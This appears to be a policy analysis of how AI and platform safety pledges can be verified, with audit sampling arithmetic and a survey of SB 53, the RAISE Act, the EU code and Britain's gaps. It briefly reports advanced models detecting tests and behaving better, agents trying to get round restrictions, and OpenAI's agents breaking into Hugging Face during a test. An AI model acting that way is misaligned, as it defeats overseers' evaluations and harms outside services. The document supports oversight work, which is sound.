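| Publication | The auditor publishes the share within 60 days of the quarter's end | The result could stay with the board |
| Consequence | The company gives outside safety researchers twice the missing amount within six months | Missing the target could cost nothing |

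The company and the committee would also have to agree on what "safety" covers. They might limit it to research on preventing severe harm from AI models, which would exclude spam filters and any tests the law already requires.

The check is fairly simple. Suppose the company uses 4 million chip-hours in a quarter (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) and labels 400,000 of them, or 10 per cent, as safety research. The auditor picks 200 of the labelled chip-hours at random, looks up the job each belonged to, and finds that 30 were spent on ordinary product work.

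- Genuine share of the sample: 170 ÷ 200 = 85 per cent.
- Estimated safety research: 85 per cent of 400,000 = 340,000 chip-hours, or 8.5 per cent of the total.
- Margin of error at 95 per cent confidence: about 5 percentage points on the 85 per cent, so the true share is probably between 8 and 9 per cent.

The company has missed its target by about 60,000 chip-hours and owes outside researchers 120,000.

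Even this version measures only quantity. A company could meet it by running large, pointless experiments in the last week of each quarter. Outside scientists would have to read the research to judge whether it was any good.

### Pledges that need only public documents

Some AI pledges are easy to check online. These include promises to publish a safety framework, name an outside auditor, or release a model report, which describes what a model can do and how the developer tested it.

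Checkers should list the required contents before they read any of the documents, so that they don't lower the standard for an impressive one. They should save a dated copy of each version and compare the date of each model report with the model's release date. One person could probably do this for one developer in a few days.

The check takes little work because it covers so little. A developer could publish a framework on time but set its danger thresholds so high that no model would cross them. It could also rewrite the framework the day before a release that would have violated it. Legislatures could detect the rewriting by comparing saved copies, but only a specialist could recognise that the thresholds were too high.

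### Pledges that need outside testing

Outsiders can test a promise about how a product behaves by using it. To test safeguards against dangerous requests, they try to get forbidden help from the model and count how often they succeed. To test watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark an image as AI-generated, they make images with the company's product, crop and compress them as people do online, and count how many the detector still recognises. They also need to run the detector on real photographs, because a detector that flagged every image would otherwise get a perfect score.

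A safeguard that passes every test can still fail in use. If testers make 300 attempts to defeat it and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, because at that rate there is about a 5 per cent chance that all 300 attempts would fail (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit when no attempt succeeds is 3 divided by the number of attempts. At a 1 per cent success rate, a million attempts by real attackers would succeed about 10,000 times. Real attackers may also be more skilled than the testers, or share a method that works every time.

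Good tests of dangerous abilities need experts in fields such as biology and computer security, and one round can take weeks. Testers also need legal protection, since companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and a company could close the account of a researcher who tried.

A company that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without making it safer in general. It could also give testers a version with stronger safeguards than the one its customers get. Some advanced models can detect a test and behave better during it. Testers can reduce these problems by keeping their questions secret, changing them often and buying access anonymously, much as testers of Instagram's safety tools used dummy accounts.

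### How many views must an auditor check?

Promises to reduce harmful posts take more work to check, because the posts are a tiny share of what people see. Suppose a platform promises to keep the prevalence of hate speech at 0.05 per cent of views, roughly what Facebook reported in 2021, and an auditor wants to measure it to within 0.01 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The standard formula for the number of randomly chosen views is:

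n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here z is 1.96, the value for 95 per cent confidence, p is the expected prevalence and d is the margin of error, both as fractions:

n = 1.96² × 0.0005 × 0.9995 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 192,000

The auditor would expect only about 96 views of hate speech among the 192,000. Chance could easily move that count up or down by 19, so even a sample this large gives a range of 0.04 to 0.06 per cent. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many views, or about 768,000.

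If two reviewers each spend 30 seconds on every item, the sample takes 3,200 hours to review, or about two years of one person's work. That is little work for a company of Meta's size. But the result covers the platform as a whole, and equally precise results for each of 20 languages would require reviewing 3.8 million views, or about 40 years of one person's work.

Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem than their workload. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless item in 2,000 as hate speech, they add about 96 false cases to the 96 real ones, and the platform appears to have twice as much hate speech as it does. Having a second reviewer check every suspected case would remove most of these errors and add little work, because there are so few cases.

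The sample would also be too small to confirm a modest improvement. If prevalence fell by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.04 per cent, a second sample would contain about 77 cases instead of 96. Chance alone could produce a gap of 19 between two samples of this size. A company that had promised this cut could therefore claim success or blame bad luck whether or not it had kept its pledge, and the auditor could not contradict it without more data.

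The same sample could give a rough estimate of recall, which Facebook never published. The auditor would wait a week and count how many of the 96 posts the company had removed by itself. With so few posts, the estimate could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points, but it would still distinguish 4 per cent from 90. The estimate would leave out posts that software deleted before anyone saw them. The company must not know which posts are in the sample, or it could remove just those.

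### Pledges that need inside access

An auditor needs the company's cooperation, or legal powers, to draw a random sample of views. An auditor also needs one or the other to check an AI developer's pledges about who can copy its model weights, how it divides its computing power, and what its most capable models do inside the company before release.

To check security, auditors can count the people and programs with access to the weights, read the access logs and hire a team to try to steal a dummy file stored under the same protection. To check internal use, they can compare the developer's rules with records of what its AI agents did, including any attempts to get round restrictions. A developer's systems change every week, so if auditors make these checks only in occasional visits, their findings may reveal little about the systems in use a few months later.

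ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal from a US advocacy group, would require developers to send the federal government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research. The reports would use figures that an auditor could check, and developers would have to report any major change within four business days.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, suggested to MPs on 30 November 2026 that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risk (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The US nuclear regulator similarly stations inspectors at power plants. It moves them on after a set time because people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share its outlook.

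A company could pass an audit but defeat its purpose by controlling what the auditors examine. It might show them a well-guarded data centre while a cloud supplier held another copy of the model's weights. It might also ask them to confirm only that it follows its own procedures, as Meta did when it hired EY to assess its moderation statistics. The audit contract should therefore let the auditors decide what to examine.

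Publication can also cause disputes. At the same session, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe. The company may have had good security reasons, but readers cannot judge that from the redacted version. A regulator with the full text could tell them whether the redactions were justified.

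### Staff who report broken pledges

Employees often know about a broken promise long before an auditor does. Much of what the public knows about Facebook's detection of hate speech comes from documents that Frances Haugen copied. Employees take a serious risk when they speak out. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company.

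Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a crime, a breach of regulations or a danger to the public. Breaking a voluntary pledge may be none of these, so an engineer who revealed that a company had broken its promise to a committee might have no protection.

California's SB 53 partly closes this gap for AI safety. The law makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published framework, so staff who report such conduct are reporting a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for concerns and send monthly updates to the person who used it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

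Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect people who report security failures and dangers in AI systems, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. A legislature that keeps a register of pledges could extend such protection to anyone who gives it evidence about an entry.

### What the law already requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

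New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it.

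| | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not required, but developers must disclose whether they used it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Usually required for the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use; the Commission can impose fines under the AI Act |
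| Senator Warner's bill | A federal board would get access 45 days before release | 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security | Blocked in September 2026 |

The two state laws mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, so they do not establish whether a developer's safeguards work. SB 53, as California passed it in 2025, counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer would therefore not have to report a theft to the state before someone was hurt, even though that would be the best time to warn people.

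Mark Warner's bill would have allowed outside testing by its AI Safety Board, which would have received 45 days' notice of a public launch. But that requirement would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and notice of a public launch might not have enabled the board to prevent the break-in.

Warner has vowed to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Other federal proposals also include outside checks. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would have let the government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,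 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June that would override state laws for three years. In exchange, private bodies licensed by a federal centre would oversee the most powerful models. If the state laws lapsed before these bodies were ready, developers would have fewer duties in the meantime than they have now.

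### Ten gaps in Britain's rules

Britain has a highly regarded testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law on the safety of frontier AI. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Five concern what the government can find out:

- It has no legal power to get access to models.
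- Nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently.
- Controls on training, containment and the use of models before release are too weak.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
- They do not have to report incidents.

The other five concern what happens next. The government has not defined which risks are acceptable, and it lacks the power to restrict or halt a model. The committee also found too little protection against irreversible releases, too few remedies for people who are harmed, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

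The institute is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The committee pointed out that this does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even if every developer gave the institute access, a company could still release a model in which the institute had found a serious fault. The power to halt a release, which the institute lacks, is therefore as important for verification as access is.

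Early access matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because no regulator can recall them after release. But the committee acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop a Chinese company from putting one online.

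The committee wanted new laws for known risks, but doubted that any single measure would be enough. It suggested combining these laws with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

Burnham's remarks to MPs twelve days later were close to the report on several points. He called for independent verification and for developers to report incidents rapidly. This was a noticeable change of tone. In April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government had answered a question about compulsory safety assessments by saying that regulators should oversee most AI where people use it. But Burnham described his principles as the start of a conversation and did not announce a bill. The government's formal reply to the committee, due by mid-January 2027, should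 show more clearly whether it plans to legislate.

### The case against compulsory checks

Compulsory checks cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. Two years of one reviewer's time is trivial for Meta but could be a tenth of the payroll of a start-up with 20 staff. SB 53 deals with this by putting its main duties only on companies with high revenue. Delay is harder to avoid. Leading developers now release new models every few months, so a 45-day wait could use up much of a model's commercial life. It could also delay a version that fixed a safety problem, unless the law exempted repairs.

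A more serious objection is that audits could expose sensitive information. A published account of how a model's safeguards failed could help someone defeat them, and giving auditors access to the weights gives spies more people to steal them from. Auditors can reduce the first risk by reporting confidentially to a regulator, and the second by working on the developer's premises. Confidential reporting requires the public to trust the regulator, but that is still better than trusting the company alone.

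There may also be too few people who can do the work. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that a few independent laboratories are making progress but that the science of testing AI is nowhere near what serious oversight needs. Its author belongs to Fathom, an organisation that promotes the licensed private bodies in the House draft, and so has a reason to stress the shortage. But the EU code also allows for a shortage, by letting a developer go ahead without qualified outside evaluators if it searches for them and cannot find any.

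According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the House draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, license these private verifiers. This could attract more people and money into testing. But if developers choose and pay their own verifier, they may favour a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. ARI's framework would also allow a private market, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Having the regulator assign verifiers would address the risk of lenient verifiers more directly.

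Anthropic proposed a lighter form of verification in June 2026. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review the findings, with penalties linked to worldwide revenue, according to Quartz (2026). This would need fewer specialists, since reviewing existing results is quicker than running new tests. But an evaluator who only reviews the company's results could miss a danger the company never tested for.

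Tests also go out of date quickly. A law that named a particular test in 2024 would now require a test that every leading model might pass. Legislators can avoid this by writing the duty to test into the law and letting a regulator choose and update the tests. But this gives the regulator a good deal of discretion, which Ted Cruz objected to in Warner's bill. Roll Call reported that he told the Senate he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Judges could protect a company from an unreasonable regulator, but they would still depend on someone else to test the model, and an appeal could easily last longer than 45 days.
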